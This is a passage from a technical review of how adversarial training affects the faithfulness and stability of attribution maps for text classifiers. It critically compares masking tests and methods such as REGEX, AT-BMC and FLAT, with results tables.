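| BERT, Civil Comments | 88% | 0.103 | 0.805 | 0.476 | 0.417 | 0.321 |
| RoBERTa, Civil Comments | 94% | 0.050 | 0.846 | 0.770 | 0.603 | 0.869 |

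Crothers and colleagues concluded that adversarial training has no consistent effect on fidelity across datasets, which is true of their table as a whole, but the table also contains two fairly regular patterns. On SST-2 and the climate tweets, fidelity rose in 7 of 16 models and fell in 9, always by less than 0.04. Each figure rests on about 200 texts, so changes this small could be sampling error. On the toxicity datasets, fidelity rose in all 16 models, often severalfold.

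The second pattern does not show a gain in faithfulness. About 91% of the comments in WikiToxic's validation set are not toxic. If the test sample had the same mix, the toxic comments could contribute only about 0.09 to the average, even if each one flipped at the first masked token. Fidelities of 0.28 to 0.64 therefore mean that the models relabeled many harmless comments as toxic when words were masked. Removing words does not make a comment more toxic, so these models became easier to push into error, which raised their fidelity scores.

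Adversarial training may have changed how the models treat unrecognisable tokens. A model that has seen many insults disguised by misspelling could learn that such a token is a sign of toxicity, and the test uses one to mask words. The averages fit this guess, since the toxicity models trained on character changes scored 0.65 and those trained on synonym swaps scored 0.51. Crothers and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for the adversarial models, while the standard ones came ready-made, so the adversarial examples may not be the only cause.

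The standard models' scores are just as hard to compare. On WikiToxic, which model ranks higher depends on how one counts the texts whose predicted class never flipped. BERT's fidelity was 0.304 and RoBERTa's 0.118, but 86% of RoBERTa's texts contributed zero because they never flipped. Dividing each score by the share of texts that did flip gives 0.33 for BERT and 0.84 for RoBERTa. When RoBERTa's prediction changed, it changed after about 16% of the tokens, compared with 67% for BERT.

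Crothers and colleagues ran the same test on texts that an attack had successfully altered. For the standard models, fidelity was usually higher on these texts than on clean ones. With TextFooler on SST-2, for example, BERT scored 0.879, compared with 0.491 on clean text. A successful attack makes the prediction depend on a few changed words, IG ranks those words highly, and masking them restores the original class. After adversarial training, fidelity on altered texts rose in 13 of the 32 cases and fell in the other 19.

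### How a score can change without the map getting better

Suppose masking the top word lowers the log-odds of the predicted class from 8 to 3. The probability falls from 99.97% to 95.3%, a drop of 4.7 points. If we divide all the classifier's logits by 4, the log-odds fall from 2 to 0.75 and the probability from 88.1% to 67.9%, a drop of 20.2 points. The predictions and the ranking of the words by IG on the logits stay the same, but comprehensiveness is about four times as high. Adversarial training can change confidence, and so can the temperature method that did well in Wang and Lin's robustness benchmark. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides comprehensiveness by the original confidence, which helps when two models start from different levels but makes almost no difference in this example, where the results are still 0.05 and 0.23. Fidelity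 avoids the problem, since rescaling the logits does not change when the class flips.

A similar doubt applies to a recent comparison of larger models. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On eight datasets, they measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency for LIME and SHAP, as well as each model's calibration (the gap between its confidence and its accuracy). Faithfulness scores often got worse and fluctuated even where accuracy held steady, and calibration often got worse too. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both differences in confidence, so the change in confidence alone could explain some of the apparent loss of faithfulness.

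Two models can differ in more than confidence. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) showed that the best and worst possible AOPC scores depend on how many words a model uses and how it combines them. Its four toy models each take four words and output 1 when all are present. The table gives the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking of the words can reach.

| Toy model | Lowest | Highest |
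|---|---|---|
| Adds weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Adds weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 if either of two words is present, plus 0.3 if either of the other two is | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 if both of two words are present, plus 0.3 if both of the other two are | 0.65 | 0.925 |

In the first model, removing the words in the correct order takes away a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. The correct ranking for the second model scores 0.90, which is higher only because that model relies mainly on one word. The worst possible ranking for the fourth model (0.65) scores higher than the best possible one for the third (0.60).

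Adversarial training could raise or lower these limits. If it makes a classifier rely on fewer words, as it does with pixels in image classifiers, the AOPC rises even when the maps are no more faithful. If it instead favours classifiers that can get the evidence from either of two words, as in the earlier $\max(a, b)$ example, the AOPC falls. Fidelity is also affected, because when a model relies on few words, masking fewer of them is enough to flip its prediction.

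The tests also run the classifier on texts unlike its training data. Crothers and colleagues averaged the internal vectors of each dataset's texts before and after masking a number of tokens equal to half the average text length. On WikiToxic, the cosine distance between the two averages was 0.40 for BERT and 0.15 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, where the average text has 12 tokens, masking just two important ones produced vectors far from those of ordinary sentences. Models respond differently to such input, which affects the score however good the map is. Crothers and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Zafar and colleagues that even untrained models get fidelity scores well above those of random masking.

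Finally, a masking test closely resembles an attack, because it alters the most important words until the classifier changes its prediction. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist such changes. A robust model should keep its prediction when masking leaves the correct label unchanged, but fidelity then gives it the worst possible score. Crothers and colleagues argue that these scores measure sensitivity to masking and should not be used to compare interpretability across models. On the toxicity datasets, models were instead more sensitive to masking after adversarial training, but those results are equally misleading.

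These objections apply beyond text. The ROAD scores that Bhusal and colleagues reported for image classifiers also compare AOPC across differently trained models.

### Baselines and normalization

Comparing attribution methods on the same classifier avoids most of these problems, because the classifier's confidence, limits and response to masked text are the same for every method. Edin and colleagues tested this with eight attribution methods and twelve public classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Correcting the scores for each model's limits hardly changed the ranking of methods within a model. A developer can therefore use a masking test to choose an explanation method for the adversarially trained classifier, even if the test can't show which classifier has the better explanations.

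A comparison of two classifiers needs at least a random baseline. Suppose removing words in the map's order gives a standard model an AOPC of 30, and removing them at random gives 10. If the adversarially trained model scores 34 and 20, its raw score is higher, but its map beats random order by only 14 points, compared with 20 for the standard model. Neither Yoo and Qi nor Crothers and colleagues report such a baseline for their adversarially trained models. Sun includes one and also removes the same number of tokens for every explanation, so that longer explanations gain no advantage. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) applies comprehensiveness and sufficiency to models that should have learned no link between the class and any word or position. Good scores on these models would have to come from something other than faithful maps.

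Edin and colleagues go further and rescale the AOPC between each model's own limits for each text:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

A perfect ranking then scores 1 for all four toy models. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the words, so beam search approximates them by building the order word by word and keeping only the best few candidates. With five candidates, the search takes about a minute for a 100-word text using BERT on one data-centre GPU. AG News needed 1,000 candidates, possibly because some words matter only in combination.

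The correction can change which model looks more faithful. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model and 0.8 for a BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for RoBERTa but poor for BERT. On longer texts, the Kendall correlation between the model rankings before and after correction was 0.87 to 0.93 for comprehensiveness on the three sentiment datasets, but only 0.25 on AG News. For sufficiency, the correlation on the sentiment datasets was 0.43 to 0.72. Edin and colleagues found eleven papers at leading machine learning venues that compared uncorrected scores across models, including work on adversarial robustness. They recommend the correction even when comparing two copies of a model trained with different random seeds.

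Some differences between the models remained after normalization. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method scored 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa combines words in ways that attribution methods do not assume. Normalization also leaves the problem of strange inputs unsolved, because the search for the limits uses the same masked texts. If a classifier responds erratically to them, the search will find the masking order that benefits most from this, and a faithful map will score poorly by comparison.

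A related bias affects softer tests, which keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score instead of removing a fixed number of words. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) noticed that a map with higher average scores keeps more words and can look more faithful for that reason alone. To compare methods on Llama and Mistral models, they raise all of a map's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average reaches a fixed target. With scores of 0.81 and 0.25, for example, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 0.9 and 0.5, so the expected share of words kept rises from 53% to 70%. The same control would matter when comparing standard and adversarially trained models, since sparser maps have lower average scores when every map's top word is scaled to the same value.

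### Training the model to expect missing words

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, include the strange inputs that masking creates in training. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, they pick a masking rate between 0% and 100% and hide that share of the tokens at random. Across 16 datasets, RoBERTa lost no accuracy on complete texts, although training took roughly twice as many epochs and was occasionally unstable. On fully masked texts, a model with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than a rule that always picks the most common class. The models trained with masking matched that rule, which is the best result to expect when only the length of the text remains.

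They then mask the top tokens in steps, recomputing the map after each step. This handles redundancy better than a fixed ranking, because the recomputed map can show when the output now depends on another word, as in the $\max(a, b)$ classifier. At every step, a statistical test compares the model's internal vectors with those it produces for randomly masked validation texts. Only the models trained with masking passed this test consistently.

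The score compares performance $e_i$ under the map's order with performance $r_i$ under random masking. With equal steps, and with $b$ the performance once everything is masked, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\sum_i (r_i - e_i)}{\sum_i (r_i - b)}$$

A map scores 0% if removing words in its order does no better than random order, and 100% if the first step removes all useful information. On SST-2, gradient saliency scored 40% and IG 45% when ranked by absolute value. IG ranked by signed value scored 106%, which is possible because removing only the words that favour a class can push the model towards the opposite one. Signed gradient times input scored −12%, worse than random. The choice between signed and absolute values alone therefore made a far larger difference than any that Yoo and Qi found between BERT and its A2T version.

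To apply this method to adversarial training, one would have to train both classifiers with masking. One would then be comparing the masked versions, which may differ from the originals in robustness as well as in their maps. Madsen and colleagues could not measure how masked fine-tuning itself changes faithfulness, because the test is invalid for a model without it. They also insist that developers should deploy the same model they measure, so a developer who adopts the test should deploy the masked version.

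Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn this requirement into part of the definition of faithfulness. An attribution must satisfy two conditions for a given set of changes to the input. Agreement means that the scores predict how much each change will alter the output, within a tolerance $\xi$:

$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$$

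Here $\Delta \ell$ is the observed change in the logit and $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ is the change implied by the scores. Validity means that training covered changes of this kind. If it did not, the effect of masking a word reflects how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar input and is weak evidence of the word's role in the original prediction. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, meets this condition for masking because it was trained to fill in masked tokens at every masking rate from 0% to 100%.

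By this standard, neither study of adversarial training used a valid test. Yoo and Qi deleted words from texts, although their classifiers were trained on complete sentences. Crothers and colleagues inserted unknown tokens, which rarely appear in ordinary fine-tuning data. Adversarial training does not prepare classifiers for these inputs, since it exposes them to synonyms, misspellings or small shifts of the embeddings and leaves the rest of the sentence in place.

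Validity is also not enough without agreement. Even if training had covered masked words, scores of 0.1 and 0 for the $\max(a, b)$ classifier would predict the effect of masking either word alone but not the drop of 2.0 from masking both. Whether this map counts as faithful depends on whether the test includes pairs of words. The tolerance $\xi$ also has to suit each model, because the same value is stricter for a classifier with large logits than for one with small logits.

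## Training on shifted embeddings: effects on attention, attributions and rationales

Most of the stability and faithfulness results so far come from models trained on altered text. Papers on embedding-space training often claim "interpretability" too, but the term varies in meaning. In some papers, it means that a person can read the embedding shifts as word swaps. In others, it means that attention weights resemble gradient saliency, that explanations do well on masking tests, or that they match human highlights.

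### Shifts that a person can read

Miyato and colleagues' method moves each word's vector in the direction that raises the loss most, which rarely leads to a real word. In an example from *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, the word that best matched the shift of "practise" was the misspelling "UNFORTUNETELY".

The paper's own method, iAdvT-Text, finds the ten nearest words to each word $i$ and computes the unit vectors $d_{ik}$ that point towards them. The shift is a weighted sum of these directions, and one gradient step sets the weights:

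$$r_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, d_{ik}, \qquad \alpha_{ik} \propto g_i \cdot d_{ik}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss for word $i$, so a neighbour gets a large weight if the loss rises steeply in its direction. In one positive text, the shift of "better" pointed to "worse". In a negative review, the largest shift pointed from "this" to "that", and making that replacement changed the prediction to "positive".

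Restricting the directions did not reduce accuracy on IMDB film reviews, where the error rate was 7.05% with standard training, 6.12% with unrestricted shifts and 6.08% with iAdvT-Text. But iAdvT-Text keeps the label "positive" when it shifts "better" towards "worse", so, like A2T-MLM, it can teach a classifier to ignore a change of meaning.

Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, argue that iAdvT-Text's shifts are still hard to interpret. A weight can be negative, which moves the word away from a neighbour, and a mixture of several directions may not point to any one word. Their method, sparsified projected gradient descent (SPGD), starts from the unrestricted shifts. It projects each one onto the direction of the best-matching of 15 neighbours, then keeps only the largest quarter of the shifts.

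The naturalness of the shifted reviews was measured by their perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. The original reviews had a perplexity of 117.9, compared with 119.0 for those shifted by SPGD, 122.5 for the unrestricted method and 123.9 for iAdvT-Text. All three kinds of training reached about 93.5% accuracy, compared with 92.7% without adversarial examples.

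A readable shift shows which replacement would damage the prediction, not how much each word contributed to it, so it cannot serve as an attribution map. Suppose "great" supplies most of a review's positive score and its nearest neighbours are "excellent" and "superb", which would supply just as much. Moving towards either neighbour barely changes the loss, so iAdvT-Text gives "great" a small shift even though it is the most important word. The unrestricted method produces a kind of attribution map, since the length of each word's shift is proportional to its gradient saliency, computed on the loss, but the same map can be computed for a standard model. *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2021) likewise observes that readable perturbations do not make a model's predictions more interpretable.

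Training on sparse shifts doesn't necessarily produce sparse attribution maps, and may instead spread saliency across more words. Suppose a four-word text has a total gradient saliency of 4, and an attacker may move one word's embedding by a distance of $\varepsilon$. To first order, the attacker can change the score by $4\varepsilon$ if one word has all the saliency, but only by $\varepsilon$ if the four words share it equally. Training against this attacker therefore favours spreading the saliency out. An attacker who may move every word's embedding by $\varepsilon$ can change the score by $4\varepsilon$ in both cases. Barham and Feizi did not measure the sparsity of any attribution map, so their experiments don't show which effect occurs in practice.

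### Attention that resembles the gradient

Kitada and Iyatomi (2020), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, moved the attack from the word vectors to the attention scores. Their classifier is a bidirectional LSTM that gives each word $i$ a score $q_i$, turns the scores into weights $a_i$ and represents the text by the weighted average $\sum_i a_i h_i$, where $h_i$ is the LSTM's vector for word $i$. They add $\varepsilon g / \lVert g \rVert$ to the scores, where $g$ is now the gradient of the loss with respect to those scores, and train the model to predict the correct label despite this change. The attack tends to shift attention from words that support the label to words that don't.

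As their measure of interpretability, they used the Pearson correlation between the attention weights and gradient saliency. They avoided rank correlation because the order of the low-scored words is noisy. Their comparison also includes Miyato's unrestricted shifts, iAdvT-Text and random noise on the attention scores. These are the correlations for the four classification datasets and for SNLI:

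| Training | SST | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.652 | 0.788 | 0.891 | 0.822 | 0.764 |
| Shifted embeddings | 0.647 | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.813 | 0.812 |
| iAdvT-Text | 0.643 | 0.839 | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.815 |
| Random noise on attention | 0.531 | 0.628 | 0.883 | 0.792 | 0.569 |
| Adversarial attention | 0.852 | 0.819 | 0.868 | 0.835 | 0.792 |
| "Interpretable" adversarial attention | 0.876 | 0.861 | 0.897 | 0.891 | 0.818 |

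Across the ten classification, question-answering and inference datasets, shifting the embeddings raised the correlation on eight, but among the classification datasets the rise was clear only on IMDB. The largest rise, from 0.459 to 0.657, was on a set of questions about very short stories. Accuracy on that set also rose, from 45% to 80%, so some of the rise in correlation may come simply from the model learning the task.

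Attacking the attention scores raised the correlation on nine of ten tasks. Random noise lowered the correlation on eight, although it raised F1 on SST from 79.3 under standard training to 81.9, about the same as the adversarial shifts (81.7). So the higher correlation, unlike the gain in F1, apparently depends on the shifts being adversarial.

The largest gain among the classification datasets, on SST, is uncertain. The first paper gives a correlation of 0.652 for the standard model and 0.852 for adversarial attention, but the 2021 follow-up gives 0.852 for the standard model. If the later figure is right, there was no gain, but it could also be a misprint or come from a different training run.

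The last row of the table has another problem. For each word, the "interpretable" variant lists the differences between its attention score and every other word's, and scales the list to a vector $u_i$ of length 1. The shift is $r_i = \alpha_i \cdot u_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is a list of weights. Kitada and Iyatomi argue that the scaling amplifies small differences in attention. But if the weights start at zero, one gradient step gives $\alpha_i = \varepsilon g_i u_i / \lVert g \rVert$, and therefore

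$$r_i = \frac{\varepsilon g_i}{\lVert g \rVert}\,(u_i \cdot u_i) = \frac{\varepsilon g_i}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

This is the same shift as in ordinary adversarial attention, regardless of how much the scores differed. The variant's higher correlations must therefore have another cause, such as a different $\varepsilon$, a detail of the code or chance. The two versions differ by up to 0.078 across the ten tasks, more than most of the changes from shifting the embeddings.

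Even a reliable gain in agreement would be weak evidence of faithfulness. Two maps can agree and both be wrong, and these two are related by construction. Suppose the class score is $f = v \cdot \sum_i a_i h_i$ and each $h_i$ depends only on its own word. The gradient for word $i$ is then

$$\nabla_{x_i} f = a_i\, m_i, \qquad m_i = J_i^\top v + (v \cdot h_i - f)\, \nabla_{x_i} q_i$$

where $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h_i$ with respect to the word's embedding. Gradient saliency is therefore the attention weight multiplied by the length of $m_i$. In an LSTM, each $h_i$ also depends on the surrounding words, which loosens the connection but does not remove it.

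As a result, concentrating the attention can raise the correlation by itself. Suppose three words have $m_i$ of lengths 1, 2 and 3. With attention weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the saliencies are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and their correlation with attention is −0.80. With weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the saliencies are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.15, and the correlation is above 0.99. Kitada and Iyatomi noticed in their visualizations that adversarial attention tended to focus strongly on a few words, so some of the improvement could come from this concentration.

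They tested only recurrent networks and left BERT for later work. *SEAT* also tests BERT, and revises the attention weights to keep them stable under small changes. It treats this stability as a sign of faithfulness, which is a form of the prediction assumption.

### REGEX: robust training plus guidance from attributions

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement*, provide more direct evidence, because they ran masking tests on several attribution methods. Their training method for BERT, REGEX, adds three terms to the ordinary loss:

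- **Virtual adversarial training** penalises differences between the predictions for the original and the shifted embeddings.
- **A gradient penalty** keeps the gradient of the loss small.
- **Explanation guidance** computes an IG map, masks the 15% of tokens with the lowest scores, and trains the attention weights to match the IG map on both the full and the masked text.

The guidance uses the model's own attributions, so it needs no human highlights. REGEX takes about twice as long to train as the standard model.

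The masking test defines sufficiency and comprehensiveness so that higher is better for both. It divides each score by the effect of removing the whole text, and averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. The paper also reports scores for random maps, as a check on how much of each gain comes from the attributions. On reviews of musical instruments, for example, IG's sufficiency rose from 0.17 to 0.58, but that of random maps rose from 0.16 to 0.52. Most of IG's apparent gain therefore came from a change in how the model responds to missing words.

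Subtracting the random score gives IG's lead over chance, first for the standard model and then for REGEX:

| Dataset | Sufficiency lead | Comprehensiveness lead |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.03 → 0.19 | 0.07 → 0.21 |
| IMDB | 0.04 → 0.19 | 0.08 → 0.15 |
| Yelp | 0.02 → 0.18 | 0.04 → 0.13 |
| Amazon, digital music | 0.05 → 0.12 | 0.04 → 0.06 |
| Amazon, pantry goods | 0.02 → −0.03 | 0.05 → 0.02 |
| Amazon, instruments | 0.01 → 0.06 | 0.03 → 0.03 |

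The lead grew on SST, IMDB and Yelp, but the results on the Amazon reviews were mixed. REGEX's attention weights, which it trains to match IG, had lower comprehensiveness than the standard model's on all three Amazon datasets.

### Separating adversarial training from the guidance

REGEX as a whole can't show what adversarial training contributes, but the paper also reports scores for versions without some of the terms, all trained and tested on SST. These are the scores of IG and of random maps, with IG's lead in brackets:

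| Training | Sufficiency, IG / random | Comprehensiveness, IG / random |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.41 / 0.38 (0.03) | 0.26 / 0.19 (0.07) |
| Guidance only | 0.42 / 0.38 (0.04) | 0.20 / 0.12 (0.08) |
| Guidance and gradient penalty | 0.33 / 0.27 (0.06) | 0.24 / 0.14 (0.10) |
| Guidance and virtual adversarial training | 0.40 / 0.23 (0.17) | 0.40 / 0.19 (0.21) |
| Both robustness terms, no guidance | 0.54 / 0.32 (0.22) | 0.39 / 0.16 (0.23) |
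| All three | 0.49 / 0.30 (0.19) | 0.43 / 0.22 (0.21) |

Li, He and colleagues were puzzled that guidance with only one robustness term gave worse sufficiency than guidance with neither. The scores of random maps fell too, which explains the result. IG's lead over random maps hardly changed with guidance alone, but grew slightly when the gradient penalty was added and a lot when virtual adversarial training was added instead.

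This is the best evidence so far that embedding-space training can make attributions for text more faithful, but the effect varies by attribution method. For DeepLIFT, virtual adversarial training and guidance raised the comprehensiveness lead only from 0.06 to 0.09, while the two robustness terms together raised it to 0.28. For plain attention weights, adding guidance to the two robustness terms raised the lead from 0.11 to 0.19. Li, He and colleagues did not test virtual adversarial training alone or report how much these scores vary between runs.

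The robust models may also have been less accurate or less confident. The version with both robustness terms and no guidance had an average F1 of 85.2 on SST, with a standard deviation of 2.8, compared with 90.1 for the standard model. Dividing by the effect of removing the whole text does not fully correct for confidence. In the earlier example of logits divided by 4, normalized comprehensiveness would still rise from 0.09 to 0.53 if the log-odds for an empty text were 0. Comparing with random maps only reduces this problem, because a drop in confidence can also change the gap between the two scores.

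It is also unclear whether the shifts themselves caused the improvement. The stated limit on their size is 0.00001. Even if this limit applied to each coordinate separately, the vectors of a 20-word text could move only about 0.001 in total. The smallest limit that Li, Xu and colleagues tested was ten times larger than that, and it gave little protection against TextFooler. The penalty compares two passes through the network, and if dropout (randomly switching off units) was active in both, their outputs would differ even without a shift. Virtual adversarial training might then have worked mainly by making the model less sensitive to dropout.

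Li, He and colleagues tested how robust predictions were on 400 IMDB reviews, using an attack that mainly changes names, places and numbers. The attack's success rate fell from 11.7% on the standard model to 3.2% on the adversarially trained one. This is little evidence of robustness to synonym swaps, since the attack rarely succeeded even against the standard model.

Two other tests also favoured REGEX. The first trains a new classifier on only the words that an attribution method ranks highest. With DeepLIFT's words, REGEX raised the F1 score on all six datasets, by 0.4 to 3.5 points. This test does not rely on the original model's confidence, but it measures whether the words help predict the label, not whether the original model used them. The paper's REGEX results for integrated gradients and gradient-times-input are identical in every row, so one column may be a copy of the other.

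The second test, like that of Zafar and colleagues, compared the top quarter of tokens in models trained from different random starts. When tokens were ranked by attention weights scaled by their gradients, the average overlap between pairs of models rose from 0.36 to 0.49, and from 0.40 to 0.54 with the larger RoBERTa model. Neither test includes versions without the guidance, so the robustness terms may not have caused the gains.

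### AT-BMC: learning to mark what people mark

*Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) combines both kinds of adversarial training with rationales marked by people. Its model, AT-BMC, has a shared encoder, one output that predicts the class, and another that marks the words that form the rationale. The rationale output is trained on the human-marked rationales, takes the predicted class as an extra input, and has an additional loss for matching the start and end of each marked phrase.

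For the word-level part of the training, the researchers changed names, places and numbers or expanded contractions, but only outside the human-marked rationales. For the embedding-space part, they used FreeLB's scheme of small steps, together with a penalty on changes in the predicted probabilities. They measured how well the marked words matched the human rationales with a token-level F1 score:

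| Training (BERT-base, average of three seeds) | Film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full AT-BMC | 50.6 | 57.3 |
| Without word changes | 48.0 | 55.5 |
| Without embedding shifts | 48.1 | 55.5 |
| Without either | 47.7 | 54.7 |
| Without phrase matching | 47.4 | 55.7 |

Adversarial training with both embedding shifts and word changes added 2.9 points on film reviews and 2.6 on MultiRC. Embedding shifts alone added 0.3 and 0.8 points, and word changes alone added 0.4 and 0.8. These separate gains are small given standard deviations of about 0.3 to 0.6. Most of the gain appeared only when the two were combined, and the paper does not explain why.

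The word changes may also have helped simply by providing more examples. They added 1,198 altered film reviews to the 1,200 training reviews with marked rationales, so nearly every marked review gained a second version. This looks more like ordinary data augmentation than a search for texts that fool the classifier. The embedding shifts were limited to 0.00001, as in REGEX. Shifts that small barely change the loss, so the added loss term may do little more than give classification more weight.

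The gain is in plausibility, not faithfulness. The class output does not depend on which words the rationale output marks, so the model could mark a sensible phrase and base its prediction on something else. Li, Hu and colleagues did not test whether removing the marked words changes the prediction. In their human evaluation, two people judged 45 of 50 extracted rationales relevant to the label on one dataset and 47 of 50 on the other, compared with 39 and 42 without phrase matching. The evaluation did not compare rationales with and without adversarial training.

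Human highlights are also an imperfect standard. In a sample of 50 errors on film reviews, the researchers attributed 24% to incomplete annotation. In one case, the model marked both "it's a very impressive film" and "wonderfully presented story", but the annotator had marked only the first phrase.

AT-BMC was more robust than standard BERT, though probably by less than its headline figures suggest. On 100 test reviews, the success rate of PWWS attacks fell from 96.7% to 26.9%, and that of TextFooler attacks from 98.9% to 57.7%. Accuracy rose from 3% to 38% under PWWS and from 1% to 22% under TextFooler. AT-BMC's figures are consistent with each other only if the attacks started from 52 correctly classified reviews, but its reported test accuracy is 94%. If it had classified 94 of the 100 reviews correctly, the success rates would be about 60% and 77%. AT-BMC's word changes also gave rationales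 no significant protection in the later study with inserted trigger text.

### Human highlights and sparsity without extra supervision

The AT-BMC comparison can't show whether adversarial training alone moves a model's explanations closer to human highlights, because every version was trained on such highlights. Li, He and colleagues did not train on highlights, but their evidence on plausibility comes from only two film reviews. In one, DeepLIFT's top words for REGEX were "wonderfully", "wonderful" (twice), "excellent" and "great". They describe the highlighted words as reasonably plausible but did not measure how well they match human annotations.

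The 2021 follow-up on attention, *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, compares attention weights with words that people marked as evidence. Its models, some of which were trained on shifted word embeddings, did not see those marks during training. It reports closer agreement when virtual adversarial training targets the attention scores. But the models with virtual adversarial training also learned from additional unlabelled text, and separating the two effects would require a standard model trained on the same text. The result also concerns attention in recurrent networks, not gradient saliency or integrated gradients in transformers.

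The evidence on sparsity in these studies is only visual. Kitada and Iyatomi saw attention concentrate on fewer words in SST examples, but they did not report a Gini index or any similar measure, and neither did the papers on REGEX and AT-BMC. The closest measurement for text still comes from Chalasani and colleagues' logistic regression on email word frequencies.

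## Training the explanation itself to be stable

Two of the papers already discussed propose training methods that act directly on the explanation, which plain adversarial training does not. FLAT (feature-level adversarial training), by Chen and Ji, trains a classifier to give a word and its substitute the same importance. FAR, a framework for robust attributions that Ivankay and colleagues adapted from images, penalises changes in the attribution map. Both methods beat plain adversarial training on every rank correlation and cosine similarity reported, but neither paper tests whether the maps are faithful.

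### FLAT: the same importance for a word and its substitute

FLAT learns an importance $\phi(w)$ between 0 and 1 for every word $w$ in the vocabulary. A one-layer network computes it from the word's embedding alone, so "kind" has the same importance in "a kind film" and "kind of dull". During training, each word passes through a random on-off mask $m$, which keeps the word with probability $\phi(w)$. After training, FLAT multiplies each embedding by $\phi(w)$ instead. For a text $s$ and its adversarial version $\tilde{s}$, the objective is

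$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[ L\big(F_\theta(m \odot s), y\big) + L\big(F_\theta(\tilde{m} \odot \tilde{s}), y\big) - \beta\,\big(H(m) + H(\tilde{m})\big) + \lambda \sum_{w_i \neq \tilde{w}_i} |\phi(w_i) - \phi(\tilde{w}_i)| \Big]$$

The entropy $H$ is highest when a word's mask is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Words that don't help the prediction therefore drift towards an importance of 0.5, and only words that affect the loss move towards 1 or 0. The last term compares only the words that the attack replaced.

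Suppose an attack changes "fantastic movie" to "marvelous movie", and "fantastic" has an importance of 0.9 while "marvelous" has 0.2. The classifier sees "marvelous" in only a fifth of its training passes, so it has to rely on "movie" in the rest. The penalty is the difference between the two importances, 0.7, and reducing it during training brings them closer together.

Multiplying the embeddings by $\phi$ also changes the attribution map. In a linear model, it multiplies each word's IG score with a zero baseline by $\phi(w)$. Suppose two words score 0.5 and 0.4 before a swap and 0.4 and 0.5 after it, so their order reverses. With $\phi$ values of 0.9 and 0.3, the scores become 0.45 and 0.12 before the swap and 0.36 and 0.15 after it, so the order holds. The new map can be perfectly faithful, because the classifier uses the scaled embeddings, but it is steadier because each word's role now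 depends less on its context. In a deep network, later layers can amplify a short vector, so a low $\phi$ doesn't guarantee that a word has little influence.

Chen and Ji tested the two added terms on an LSTM trained on SST-2 with TextFooler:

| Terms in the loss | Accuracy, unaltered text | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy and importance penalty | 84.79 | 17.76 |
| Entropy only | 83.96 | 9.99 |
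| Importance penalty only | 84.34 | 8.18 |
| Neither | 84.40 | 8.35 |

Without the entropy term, all the masks stayed close to 1, so the penalty had almost nothing to equalise. The importances of synonyms varied more when the penalty was removed. Only the combination helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. With $\lambda = 0.001$, a replaced word can add at most 0.001 to the loss, so the 8-point drop without the penalty is surprising. The version with neither term should be nearly the same as plain adversarial training, yet its accuracy differs by 4 points from the 12.36% that plain adversarial training reached in the main experiment. Each figure comes from a single run, and this gap suggests how much runs can differ. The ablation also measures only accuracy, so it does not show which term made the maps more stable.

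A simpler alternative is to give all similar words one shared mask. Chen and Ji tried this with a CNN on AG News, and accuracy under TextFooler was below 2%, compared with 8.74% for the standard CNN. However, they sorted 21,821 words into at most 50 groups, so each group held more than 400 words on average, most of which can't be synonyms.

### How much FLAT steadied the maps

The table gives the Kendall correlation between the maps of original and attacked texts, first for standard BERT and then for BERT trained with FLAT.

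| Method and attack | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, TextFooler | 0.35 → 0.44 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.39 → 0.45 | 0.44 → 0.58 |
| IG, PWWS | 0.37 → 0.44 | 0.36 → 0.41 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.52 → 0.64 |
| LIME, TextFooler | 0.14 → 0.21 | 0.13 → 0.14 | 0.07 → 0.11 | 0.08 → 0.12 |
| LIME, PWWS | 0.14 → 0.25 | 0.13 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.08 → 0.13 |

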